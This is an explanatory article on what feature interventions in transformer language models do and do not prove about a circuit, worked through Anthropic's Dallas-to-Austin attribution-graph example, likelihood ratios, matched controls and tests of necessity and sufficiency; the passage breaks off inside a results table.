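# What a successful feature intervention does and does not prove about a circuit

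## What is a feature intervention, and which claims is it used to support?

In a feature intervention, a researcher changes the strength of a feature inside a neural network while the network processes a text, then records how the output changes. A feature is an internal variable that seems to correspond to something recognisable, such as the state of Texas. These experiments belong to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a model does by the computations inside it. Researchers usually use them to test a circuit claim, which states that certain components, connected in a certain way, produce a certain behaviour. If the claim is true, strengthening or weakening one of the components should change the output in a direction the researcher can predict beforehand. The prediction quite often comes true, but what follows from this is less clear, because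 researchers have used the same kind of success to support claims of very different strength.

### The parts of a language model

The models discussed here are transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. For every token position it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer adds to that list. After any layer, the residual stream therefore equals the token's initial representation plus everything the layers so far have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field). This makes it easy for experimenters to replace one contribution with another.

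These contributions come from attention layers and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers. Attention carries information from one token position to another, and the attention pattern is the set of weights that determines how much each position draws on each earlier one. MLP layers process each position separately through many simple units, called neurons, and often recall facts. At the last position, the model turns the final residual stream into a score for each possible next token, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

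### Features, and a readable stand-in for the model

Researchers experiment on features rather than neurons because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. A feature here is a direction or unit inside the model that a researcher treats as a single variable with an activation strength. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to track a concept and causally affect how that concept shows up in behaviour. The first definition is safer because the second assumes the causal effect that an intervention is supposed to test.

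In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic obtained features by training a transcoder, a substitute for a model's MLP layers that computes their output from features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream at one layer. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the feature is active and the sum is its activation; otherwise its activation is zero. An active feature adds its activation times a fixed vector to the predicted MLP output. In the team's preferred version, the cross-layer transcoder, each feature has one such vector for its own layer and another for each later layer. Training pushes the predicted MLP outputs towards the real ones and penalises having many features active at once. The team's largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, has 30 million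 features, of which an average of 235 are active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%.

Replacing the model's MLP layers with the transcoder's features gives a replacement model that only roughly matches the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement model agreed with the original about the most likely next token on 50% of test prompts, excluding easy cases where the original was more than 80% confident. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add back, as fixed error terms, whatever the transcoder got wrong on that prompt, and hold the attention patterns and some scaling factors at the values they had in the original. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

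Ameisen and colleagues compute an attribution graph from it, which shows how the active features contribute to each other and to the output on one prompt. The nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. Each edge out of a feature has a value equal to the feature's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target. These connections are linear when the attention patterns are fixed, so the values on all the edges into a feature add up to that feature's total input.

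Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning cuts the number of nodes about tenfold but loses roughly 20% of the behaviour explained. People then label each feature by reading texts on which it is active and looking at the tokens it promotes. They also group features that seem to play the same role into a supernode, which they treat as one node. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this grouping is "inherently somewhat subjective", and they tried several automatic methods without finding one that met their needs.

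### The capital of the state containing Dallas

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might get there in two steps, as a person probably would, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Or it might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in its training data.

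The attribution graph in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* contains both a two-step path and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Features for Dallas, with some help from features for the word "state", activate a group of features about Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capital cities, which the researchers label "say a capital". Together, these two groups raise the probability of "Austin", both directly and through a third group labelled "say Austin". Another edge runs from Dallas to "say Austin" without passing through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that genuine two-step reasoning coexists in the model with a shortcut.

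The Texas supernode consists of several features, each active in its own range of Texas-related contexts. None of them represents the state as such or is specific to Dallas or Austin. The researchers judged that, on this prompt, the features' main common function is to represent Texas in general.

### Why researchers go back to the original model

Everything in the graph describes the stand-in. The error terms guarantee that the stand-in outputs "Austin" as the original does, so the match is no evidence that the two work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve near a point, where the approximation equals the curve at the point itself but may diverge from it as soon as one moves away.

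Ameisen and colleagues also give a case where the stand-in and the original model might well differ. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a simpler transcoder, with separate features for each layer, yields a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapses this chain into features at the first layer, which makes the graph much easier to read. But Copenhagen and Denmark features also showed signs of reinforcing each other from layer to layer. If the original model does this, the cross-layer graph omits it while still arriving at the right country. Ameisen and colleagues call the extent to which the stand-in and the original share their mechanisms mechanistic faithfulness, and measuring it requires perturbing both models and comparing the effects. An attribution graph is thus a source of hypotheses, which are tested by intervening on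 the original model.

### What happens in an intervention

Suppose a Texas feature has activation *a* on the Dallas prompt. The researcher multiplies *a* by a number *M*, called the steering factor. A factor of 0 removes the feature's contribution, which is one form of ablation, and a factor of −1 reverses it. The feature originally contributed *a* times its fixed vector to the MLP output, so the edit amounts to adding (*M* − 1)·*a* times that vector wherever the feature contributes in the original model. The later layers then run on the altered residual stream. The researcher measures the activations of later features, usually as a percentage of their original values, and the new output probabilities, then compares both with what the researcher expected from the graph.

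Lindsey's team mostly suppressed features with a factor of −2. By the formula above, this shifts the residual stream three times as far as removing the feature would. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that such choices are ad hoc. Setting features to zero often has little effect on the output, and they suspect this is because their edits capture only part of each mechanism, so the experimenter has to overcompensate.

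A cross-layer feature contributes to many layers, so adding the change at each of them risks counting it twice. The third layer, for example, may already respond to the change at the second and then receive its own change as well. Constrained patching avoids this. The researcher chooses a range of layers, works out in advance what the MLP outputs in that range would be if only the feature's contribution were altered, and holds them at those values. The model computes freely again after the last layer of the range. The attention patterns stay as they were in the original run, so the experiment cannot detect any effect the edit would have had on where the model attends. Some of the effects on other features follow from the set-up alone, and the informative ones are mostly indirect. If feature A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A directly affects B, and the open question is whether C and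 the output change too.

Interventions on the Dallas prompt largely had the expected effects. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their feature labels and groupings before measuring anything, then suppressed one supernode at a time. With the Dallas features at −2, the Texas and "say Austin" groups fell to zero while "say a capital" stayed largely as it was, and the model's top answers became the capitals of other states, Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). Suppressing the features for the word "capital" reduced "say a capital" but hardly changed Texas. Suppressing the Texas features alone reduced the probability of "Austin" from 98% to a few per cent.

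In the best-known result, the researchers swapped one state's features for another's. They first ran the same analysis on a prompt about the state containing Oakland and found a group of California features in the same place as the Texas features in the Dallas graph. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". They repeated this with features from four other prompts, with the Texas features held at −2 in every swap.

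| Features put in place of Texas | Prompt that supplied them | Steering factor | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | the state containing Oakland | +2 | Sacramento (97%) |
| Georgia | the state containing Savannah | +2 | Atlanta (78%) |
| British Columbia | the province containing Vancouver | +8 | Victoria (92%) |
| China | the country containing Shanghai | +8 | Beijing (66%) |
| Byzantine Empire | the empire containing Thessaloniki | +8 | Constantinople (93%) |

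An edit that merely damaged the model would be very unlikely to produce the correct capital all five times. The last three replacements needed a much stronger intervention than the first two. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for things other than US states may fit less naturally into the circuit this prompt activates.

### Seven claims about the Texas features

What do the results establish? Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes the California swap and adds that it "indicates that the model is using the intermediate step to determine its answer". This is a statement about what the model does when nobody interferes with it, and the evidence is a run in which somebody did. The inference may be a good one. Still, it is an inference, and it is only one of several that a reader might draw from the same experiment:

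1. The Texas features matter. Changing them changes the answer, at least on this prompt and with a change of this size.
2. The Texas features are necessary. Without them the model would not say "Austin".
3. The Texas features are sufficient. Given suitable conditions elsewhere in the model, their activity is enough to bring "Austin" about.
4. The model normally goes through the Texas features. In an ordinary run, Dallas activates them and they in turn produce "Austin".
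5. The Texas features mean "Texas". They do not stand for something broader, such as the American South, or for something else that happens to go along with Texas on this prompt.
6. Nothing important is missing. The groups and edges in the graph include everything that contributes appreciably to the answer.
7. No rival account fits as well. No different circuit, and no different reading of the same features, would have led one to expect the same results.

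These claims are easy to confuse, partly because a single phrase like "the model uses its Texas features" can express nearly all of them, but one can be true when another is false. For example, if the shortcut from Dallas to "say Austin" were strong enough to produce the answer by itself, the Texas features could matter without being necessary. A feature's label could also be exactly right in a graph that omits half of the computation. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about the field as a whole, noting that an analysis can identify a real causal pathway and leave open whether others operate alongside it. How much of a computation a graph covers is a separate measurement, for which Ameisen and colleagues have a completeness score.

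A single success directly supports only the first claim. The interventionist theory of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward has worked out in detail, explains why. On this theory, X is a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y in the circumstances at hand. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Causation and Manipulability*, an intervention must by itself fix the value of X, must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, must not result from anything that affects Y by such a route, and must leave the other causes of Y as they were. A drug trial breaks the second condition if simply being handed a pill makes patients feel better. If an edit to the Texas features meets these conditions and changes the answer, that one edit is enough, because the claim says only that such an edit exists. Suppressing the Texas features is a cleaner test than swapping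 them for California features, because the swap alters two groups of features at once, and the California features might produce "Sacramento" even without the removal of Texas.

The other six claims need more evidence than one example can give, because they concern what happens under other conditions, in the undisturbed run, or in parts of the model that the intervention did not directly change. *Causation and Manipulability* describes a parallel in genetics. One group of genes produces a trait, and a second group, normally silent, takes over if the first fails. Switching off only the first group leaves the trait in place, and a geneticist who stopped there would wrongly conclude that those genes do nothing. The geneticist can discover the structure only by keeping the second group silent while varying the first, and then doing the reverse.

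## Could the intervention have failed if the graph were wrong?

A successful prediction supports a claim only to the extent that it was likely to fail if the claim was false. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, are confident that the Dallas experiment meets this condition. They treat it as the standard for newer interpretability methods and write of the California swap that "if the explanation had been incorrect, the check would have refuted it". They acknowledge that the manipulated features belong to the transcoder and not to the original model, but argue that a bad transcoder would tend to predict effects that don't appear in the original model's answers. This is true of some of the effects that researchers measure after an intervention, but others follow from the arithmetic of the experiment and would appear even if the original model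 worked quite differently.

### How much a success is worth

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of a result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if a stated rival is true:

likelihood ratio = P(result | claim) / P(result | rival)

A likelihood ratio of 1 means the result favours neither the claim nor its rival. A ratio of 20 means that someone who thought the two equally probable beforehand should now consider the claim 20 times as probable as the rival. Suppose the claim is that the model uses the Texas features to get from Dallas to Austin, and the rival is that any large edit in the same layers would disrupt the answer. Either way, "Austin" should become less probable after the edit, so seeing this gives a ratio near 1. Seeing "Sacramento" gives a higher ratio, because a random disruption would seldom produce it.

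The likelihood ratio does not account for rivals that nobody has stated. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) gives the example of seeing one white swan. This is very probable if 90% of swans are white and impossible if all swans are black, so the ratio between those two claims is infinite. Yet one white swan is hardly any evidence for the 90% figure, because almost any other percentage would fit as well. Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, therefore asks for severe tests. A claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and if, with high probability, it would have passed less well had it been false in any way. Severity also depends on how researchers chose what to test and report, which the likelihood ratio does not include and which is discussed in a later section.

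We can't calculate the severity of a feature intervention, because nobody has a complete list of the ways a circuit claim can be wrong. But we can ask whether each measurement could have come out differently, and with a suitable control we can estimate the ratio against a particular rival explanation.

### Effects that the set-up guarantees

The edges into a feature add up to its total input, or pre-activation, only if nothing between the source and the target changes in response to the source. In an ordinary run, both the attention patterns and the normalisation factors that rescale the residual stream before each layer would change. With both frozen, only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers remain between one feature's output and the next feature's input. The direct effect of one feature on another is then linear, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) states, and Hanna,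 Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) note in *circuit-tracer* that it can be computed exactly.

Write the edge as *a*·*w*, the source's activation times the strength of its connection to the target. Multiplying the source's activation by *M* replaces *a*·*w* with *M*·*a*·*w* and leaves the target's other inputs alone. The target's pre-activation therefore changes by

*M*·*a*·*w* − *a*·*w* = (*M* − 1) × the value of the edge.

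With an edge of 3 and a steering factor of −1, the target's input changes by −2 × 3 = −6. If its other inputs come to 2, its total goes from 5 to −1. The target switches off, and the researcher records its activation as 0% of the original, as the graph implied.

This drop would occur in the original model too, however that model works. With constrained patching, if the target reads the residual stream at the end of the patched range, the edit reaches it exactly as in the formula. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that, with attention patterns fixed, the confirmation of direct effects is "nearly forced", and that it is guaranteed when the intervention ends at the layer where the target reads.

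If we pick two directions in the residual stream at random and call one the source feature and the other the target, adding some of the first will change the reading along the second by an amount we can calculate in advance, unless the two are exactly perpendicular. The experiment would succeed even if the model used neither direction. Its success is therefore no evidence that the model uses the connection, because the result is equally likely either way (a likelihood ratio of 1).

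When Lindsey's team suppressed the Dallas features at −2 on the Dallas prompt, the Texas group fell to zero. By the formula, the input to the Texas features changed by −3 times the Dallas features' direct contribution. If that contribution was at least a third of the total, a fall to zero was almost certain, so the result is weak evidence about Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model's top answers also changed to Albany and Sacramento, which is considerably stronger evidence.

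### Knock-on effects

Ameisen and colleagues therefore regard the knock-on effects as the part of the experiment that tests the graph. Suppose that in the earlier chain from A through B to C, where C makes token X more probable, the edge from A to B is 3, from B to C is 4, and from C to X is 5. B also receives 1 from other sources and C receives 2, so their total inputs are 4 and 6 respectively.

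The researcher now removes A by setting its steering factor to 0. B's input drops from 4 to 1, which the set-up guarantees. An edge is proportional to the activation of its source, so according to the graph the edge from B to C should shrink to a quarter, from 4 to 1. C should then fall from 6 to 3, and its contribution to X should fall from 5 to 2.5.

Whether C falls to 3 depends on the original model. B's drop means only that a certain weighted sum of the residual stream has become smaller. In the transcoder, a smaller sum makes B write less of its vector. The original model's MLP may do the same, or it may have been responding to something else that usually accompanies B, in which case C stays at 6. Features that were inactive before the edit may also switch on and dampen its effect, which Ameisen and colleagues call self-correction. If C and X move by roughly the calculated amounts, that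 is real evidence for B's place in the chain, because the prediction could have failed in several ways.

The test is weaker if A also has a direct edge to C, because that edge guarantees part of C's fall. For example, Dallas has a direct edge to "say Austin", so a fall in "say Austin" after Dallas is suppressed doesn't prove that the effect went through Texas.

Constrained patching can also hide real knock-on effects. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of intervening on a layer-1 feature over layers 1 to 5. The edit changes features in layer 3, but the MLP outputs in layers 4 and 5 keep the values computed at the outset, which overwrites some or all of the effects those layer-3 features would have had. A range that ends earlier allows these effects but misses whatever the edited feature writes to layers beyond it.

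Their alternative, iterative patching, recomputes the features inside the range, but it does so with the transcoder. The knock-on effects there are therefore those of the replacement model, and they test the original model only once its own layers take over. Hanna and colleagues' library for tracing circuits in open models uses iterative patching by default and offers constrained patching and a direct-effects mode as options. A report that "the downstream feature fell as predicted" can mean quite different things depending on which method was used.

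### How well graphs predict effects in general

Ameisen and colleagues ran more general checks of whether interventions have the effects that the graphs predict. In one, they took 20 prompts and ablated every feature in each graph, from the feature's own layer to two layers later. They recorded how much each downstream feature changed relative to its original activation, and compared this with the ablated feature's influence on it, a score that combines all the paths between the two features in the graph. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, averaged 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation.

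That is a fairly strong relationship, but the setup guarantees part of it. Targets that read within the patched layers receive only the direct effect, and the correlation pools them with targets in later layers. The correlation also ignores direction, because the influence score has no sign. A connection that is excitatory in the graph but inhibitory in the model would still raise the correlation if it was strong in both.

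The researchers also compared the local replacement model as a whole with the original model. They made the same perturbation in both, at a single token position and with attention patterns fixed, then compared the resulting changes at each later layer. One layer after the perturbation, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 means no relation) and a normalised mean squared error of about 0.4 (0 would be a perfect match). The discrepancies compounded in later layers, where the direction of the change became gradually less accurate and its size could be badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the errors in size arise because the local replacement model does not readjust its normalisation factors. Making the transcoder larger did not help, and it made some of these measures slightly worse.

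Graphs predict an intervention's effects well near the edit, but the set-up guarantees much of what they predict there. Their predictions are much less accurate further away, where they could really fail.

The published case studies probably succeed partly because their tests are easy to pass. Ameisen and colleagues describe their own validation as "very coarse". They typically perturb a whole supernode and check whether other supernodes and the output move in the expected direction, using whichever range of layers gives the largest effect (a practice discussed in a later section). The graph, however, contains a value for every edge. If only one of a supernode's six members had any effect, or if an edge of 3 should have been 1, suppressing the whole supernode would still move everything in the expected direction, and the test would miss the error.

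Two arithmetic interventions by Ameisen and colleagues illustrate a sharper prediction. Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has separate paths for the last digit of the sum and for its approximate size. When the researchers reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The first digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The researchers caution against reading too much into such digit patterns. A purely directional test would have counted both interventions as successes, because in both the last digit changed and the first did not.

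Another reason directional successes are weak evidence is that a wrong graph can get the direction right by chance. If that chance were even, each correct prediction would have a likelihood ratio of at most 2. The ratio is probably even lower for the model's main answer. "Austin" starts at 98% probability on the Dallas prompt, so any edit that changes this probability much must lower it.

### Giving other features the same treatment

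A matched control measures how often other features produce the same result. It applies the same intervention to features that match the chosen ones in every property except the one the claim is about. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran such controls on thousands of swaps like the one from Texas to California.

They used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with a public cross-layer transcoder of about 2.5 million features. They prompted the model for four kinds of fact: the capital of the state containing a given city, the author of the book with a given character, the founder of the company that makes a given product, and the first name of the painter of a given picture. They used fixed rules to sort each graph's features into labelled groups, according to where the features became active on a few short test prompts.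 To swap Indiana for Minnesota, for example, they suppressed the Indiana groups at a factor of −2 and amplified the Minnesota groups, by default at a factor of 20. A swap counted as a hit if the new answer appeared in the model's next few words.

Birardi and Paulo let attention change, so fewer of the effects follow from the set-up than in Anthropic's experiments. They added the features' vectors at each later layer, which risks the double counting that constrained patching avoids, but they did the same for the controls. For the random control, they drew the same number of features in each layer as in the labelled set, all from outside the concept groups. For the influence-matched control, they ignored the labels and took the most influential features in each graph until their combined influence equalled that of the labelled set.

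| Domain | Swaps | Labelled features | Random features | Influence-matched features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% (of 56 swaps) |

The comparison may not be fair, because the labelled features had more chances to succeed. Whenever a swap failed at the default strength, the researchers searched for a better strength, using the same search for all three arms. But for the labelled features they also kept the best of seven combinations of groups, such as the state alone or the state with its capital. The random arm had the best of three draws, and the influence-matched arm had only one set.

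Without searching or choosing, the labelled features succeeded on 31.4% of the state swaps and the random ones on 4.6%. The 4.6% is hard to reconcile with the 0.7% in the table, because the best of three draws cannot succeed less often than the average draw. The two analyses must have scored or run the control differently. The labelled features do far better in both, but the exact size of their lead is uncertain.

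In a smaller experiment, Birardi and Paulo used human labels. Only the Dallas graph had a published human annotation, so they made Dallas the target of 49 swaps, one from each of the other states. They suppressed the same features in every swap and varied only the ones they amplified.

| Amplified features | States redirected to Austin (of 49) | Hits per attempt | Average number amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
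| Automatic labels | 40 | 30.1% | 96.5 |
| Human labels | 38 | 26.2% | 4.0 |
| 100 most influential, no labels | 6 | 12.2% | 100 |
| Human-selected features, labels shuffled | 0 | 0.0% | 3.4 |

Interventions using the human labels worked almost as well as those using the automatic labels, even though they amplified about four features at a time, with about a tenth of the influence of the top 100. The total influence of the amplified features therefore cannot be what determines whether an intervention succeeds.

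The labelled sets again had up to seven attempts at each state, and the top 100 had only one. Counted by attempt, the labelled sets' lead shrinks to 30.1% against 12.2%. Extra attempts do not explain the whole lead, because the shuffled set also had them and never succeeded. In an earlier run, the influential features had inherited the automatic labels, so the researchers could try different combinations of them. The top 200 then redirected 82% of the states, compared with 2% when they were amplified all together. Birardi and Paulo discarded that run as unfair to their own method, but it suggests that much of the labels' value is in helping researchers choose which features to leave out.

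### Losing an answer and gaining a particular one

Birardi and Paulo also counted how often the original answer disappeared, whether or not the intended one replaced it. The rates below use the default settings, without any search.

| Domain | Original answer lost: labelled | Original answer lost: random | New answer appears: labelled | New answer appears: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 92.8% | 83.4% | 31.4% | 4.6% |
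| Books | 64.4% | 88.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Products | 64.4% | 87.4% | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Paintings | 37.8% | 74.4% | 4.4% | 0.0% |

In three of the four domains, the random features removed the original answer more often than the labelled ones did. Dividing the labelled rate by the random rate gives a likelihood ratio of 1.1 for state capitals, 0.7 for both books and products, and 0.5 for paintings. The disappearance of the original answer, taken alone, is therefore almost no evidence either way for state capitals, and some evidence that the features were the wrong ones in the other three domains.

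Many different edits can disrupt a computation enough to lose its result, but an edit that produces a particular other answer has to supply information about that answer. On the state prompts, swapping labelled features at the default settings most often made the model stop naming the old capital without naming the new one, which happened in 63.3% of swaps.

The random edits amplified some features by a factor of 20 and suppressed others, and suppression alone might remove the answer less often. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about any experiment that shows only that the answer became less probable, as "Austin" did when Lindsey's team suppressed the Texas features. Suppressing the Dallas features was more informative, because "say a capital" stayed largely unchanged and the model named capitals of other states. General damage would probably not leave that ability intact.

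For redirection, the ratios are much larger. Suppose the claim is that the features labelled "Minnesota" carry information that steers the model towards Minnesota's capital, and the rival is that any set of features of the same size, from the same layers and outside the concept groups, would do as well under the same treatment. A hit on a state swap then has a likelihood ratio of 72.8 / 0.7, or about 104, with the rates after searching, and 31.4 / 4.6, or about 7, with the default rates. If the rival is instead that highly influential features would do as well whatever their labels, the ratio is 72.8 / 4.2, or about 17.

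The evidence from paintings is less convincing. On the 56 swaps with an influence-matched control, the labelled features hit on 16.1% and the control on 7.1%, a ratio of 2.3. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size (p = 0.23).

The test could also have counted against the claim. Using the rates after searching, a failed state swap is about 3.7 times as probable under the rival random-features hypothesis as under the claim, and 27% of the state swaps did fail. Multiplying the ratios for all 2,450 swaps together would be wrong, though, because the swaps reuse the features of the same 50 states.

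The same reasoning supports Anthropic's five swaps on the Dallas prompt. If random edits to Claude 3.5 Haiku produced the intended capital 4.6% of the time, the chance of five hits in five independent tries would be about one in five million. This assumes that the two models are alike in this respect and that the five swaps were not selected from a larger set.

All these ratios are evidence against explanations in which the labels make no difference, but not against the possibility that the amplified features simply write the answer into the output. The sets for Minnesota can include features that directly promote "Saint Paul". Multiplying their activation by 20 necessarily raises the score of that name, even if the model never ordinarily goes from a city to its state and then to the capital. Features for the state alone make a better test of the chain, since they depend more on later features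 to turn a state into its capital. At the default strength, swapping only those features redirected the model on 24.1% of the state pairs.

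## Does it show that a component is necessary or sufficient?

On the Dallas prompt, suppressing the Texas features made "Austin" unlikely, and activating the California features in their place made the model answer "Sacramento". Whether the Texas features are necessary for "Austin", and the California features sufficient for "Sacramento", depends on the prompts, on how the output is measured, and on the values that replace the features' own activations.

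### Definitions

Let *Y* be a measure of the output, averaged over the chosen prompts. A common choice is the margin, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a particular wrong one. Let *r* be the value that the researcher writes over the activation of a component C, and let *τ* be the smallest change that counts as breaking or restoring the behaviour. To test for necessity, the researcher starts from a run in which the model gives the right answer. C is necessary if

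*Y*(working run) − *Y*(working run with *r* in place of C) ≥ *τ*.

To test for sufficiency, the researcher starts from a run that does not produce the answer. If the answer of interest is "Austin", this could be a run on the Oakland prompt. The researcher then gives C the activation it had in the working run. C is sufficient if

*Y*(failing run with C restored) − *Y*(failing run) ≥ *τ*.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls the removal test noising and the restoration test denoising, and stresses that neither result implies the other.

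Whether C counts as necessary depends heavily on the choice of *τ*. If *Y* is the margin between the right and wrong answers and *τ* equals that whole margin, C is necessary only if replacing it eliminates the right answer's lead. With a smaller *τ*, C may count as necessary even if replacing it only makes the model less confident in the right answer.

The restoration test also relies on the rest of the model. The California features may be enough to bring about "Sacramento" on the Dallas prompt, but only because other features promote capital cities and later layers combine the two. Whether a whole circuit is sufficient by itself is a different question. To answer it, the researcher overwrites everything else and checks that little changes:

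*Y*(working run) − *Y*(working run with *r* in place of everything outside the circuit) ≤ *ε*,

where *ε* is the largest shortfall the researcher will tolerate. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a model trained on protein sequences, used this procedure, setting every component outside the proposed circuit to zero. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure whether their simplified diagrams are sufficient in this sense. The diagrams often leave out parts that are necessary but "boring", such as features that are active on any maths problem.

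Restoring a component late in the model can easily produce a positive result. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by promoting "Prize". Removing the head, the neuron or either word breaks the behaviour. Restoring the neuron alone brings the behaviour back, because its restored activation already contains the result of the earlier steps. In the same way, restoring the "say Austin" features would probably bring back "Austin", but we would learn nothing about how the model got there from Dallas.

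### Two components joined by AND, by OR or by addition

Even in a very small circuit, the two tests can disagree completely. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built a toy model in which two attention heads, A and B, feed a single unit. Each head outputs 1, except that B outputs 1.5 in the additive version, and removing a head sets its output to 0. If *x* is the sum of the two heads' outputs, the unit computes one of three functions:

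- AND: max(0, *x* − 1)
- OR: 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*)
- additive: *x*

| Head A | Head B | AND | OR | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| present | removed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| removed | present | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| removed | removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that a researcher tests only A, first by removing it while B is present and then by restoring it while B is missing. The table gives these effects on the unit:

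| Test of A | AND | OR | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove A from the working run | falls by 1 | no change | falls by 1 |
| Restore A to the failing run | no change | rises by 1 | rises by 1 |

By symmetry, the same holds for B in the AND and OR versions. Removing components one at a time therefore misses both members of an OR pair, even though the behaviour fails when both are removed. Restoring components one at a time misses both members of an AND pair, because neither has any effect while the other is missing. Both tests detect a component whose effect adds to that of the others.

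Some automated search methods remove components in sequence and leave out any whose removal changes nothing. If either of two heads, A or B, is enough to produce the behavior (an OR pair), such a search discards whichever it tries first and then finds the other indispensable. It may therefore find B "necessary" only because it tried A first.

Chen and colleagues sorted the connections inside GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, by which of the two tests found them. The model's main task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the answer is "Mary". They classed a connection as AND if only the removal test found it, OR if only the restoration test found it, and additive if both did.

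They then removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the output probabilities changed. Removing two AND connections changed them about as much as removing one, while removing two additive connections changed them much more than removing one. Removing a single OR connection had little effect, but the sorting made this nearly certain, because a connection that mattered alone would not have been classed as OR. The comparison between one and two AND connections is better evidence, since it could easily have come out differently.

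The AND connections mostly came from heads with different functions, and the OR connections mostly from heads with the same function. This is expected if components with different functions must work together, while components with the same function can replace each other. The boundaries between the classes are less certain, because some additive connections end up in the wrong class if one test selects more connections than the other. The researchers therefore assumed that the sorting works best when both tests select the same number.

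Most real components probably fall somewhere between these pure types. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure where a component falls by subtracting its restoration effect from its removal effect. They call the result the interaction. In the toy model it is

*Y*(both present) − *Y*(only A) − *Y*(only B) + *Y*(neither).

This is +1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for addition. In a real model, B corresponds to everything that carries information around the component.

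Researchers ranked the attention heads of several models by the effect of removing each head and by the effect of restoring it, then compared the two rankings. In GPT-2 small, the rankings agreed almost perfectly (a Spearman correlation of 0.996) on a grammar task whose two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. For the sentences about Mary and John, the correlation was 0.92 when the second prompt only swapped the names and 0.51 when it differed more from the original. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation with the more different prompt was 0.15. How important a head appears can therefore depend heavily on whether researchers remove it or restore it.

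### What takes the component's place

In a removal test, the researcher has to choose *r*, the value that replaces the component's activation. According to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), some projects use zero, some use the component's average activation over a dataset, and others use its activation on another prompt. Supporters of the last option argue that zeros and averages can put the model into states that no real text would produce.

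Replacing a component's activation with zero removes everything the component contributes, whereas replacing it with the activation from a paired prompt removes only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Exchanging activations between these prompts affects components that represent which leader the sentence is about, but not a component that represents that the answer should be a country, because its activation is about the same on both prompts.

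In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the margin, which is the logit of the correct letter minus the logit of the other. Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons from two layers, mainly by how much setting their activations to zero reduced the margin, and intervened only at the last token of the prompt.

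Setting all 12 neurons to zero reduced the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had practically no effect. Yavuz also measured all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. The effect of a subset was almost exactly the sum of its neurons' individual effects (*R*² = 0.99), and no pair of neurons interacted noticeably. Rephrasing the questions barely changed the ranking of the subsets (Spearman correlations of 0.96 to 1.00). On ten new questions, zeroing the same neurons reduced the margin by 24%.

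By the usual standards, this is a well-tested group of neurons, and a researcher might well have announced a circuit for recalling capitals. But the effect disappeared when Yavuz replaced the activations with other values:

| Replacement for the 12 activations | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| Zero | −27% |
| Values from a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Values from a question with the other correct letter | +1% |
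| Average over other capital questions | 0% |

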